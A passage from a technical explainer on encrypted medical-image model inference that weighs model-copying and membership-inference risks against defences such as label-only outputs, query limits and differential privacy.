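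Access to the weights gives an attacker more information to exploit. *Split HE* (2022) gives the client the middle part of the model in readable form and acknowledges that a malicious client might use it to learn about the training set. The provider of an encrypted ViT also has most of the weights, but it can't submit an image of its choice in the usual way without the key.

### What the defences cost

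The simplest defence is to return less information. A label alone gives someone trying to copy the model much less than a full set of scores, and it makes membership inference harder too. But a doctor would want to know whether the model was 51% or 99% sure of pneumonia. Under homomorphic encryption, returning only the label would also be slow, because the server would have to compare encrypted scores to find the highest.

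Limits on the number of queries don't affect accuracy. Yan recommends combining them with accounts tied to known users, checks for unusual behaviour and regular key changes. But copying can look like normal use. A hospital that sends 200 films a day reaches 5,000 in 25 days, so a limit low enough to stop someone copying the model slowly would also block a legitimate customer.

Training with differential privacy protects the patients whose data is used, but it usually lowers accuracy, especially for small datasets and rare conditions. It doesn't prevent someone from copying the model, because they want its general behaviour rather than information about particular patients.
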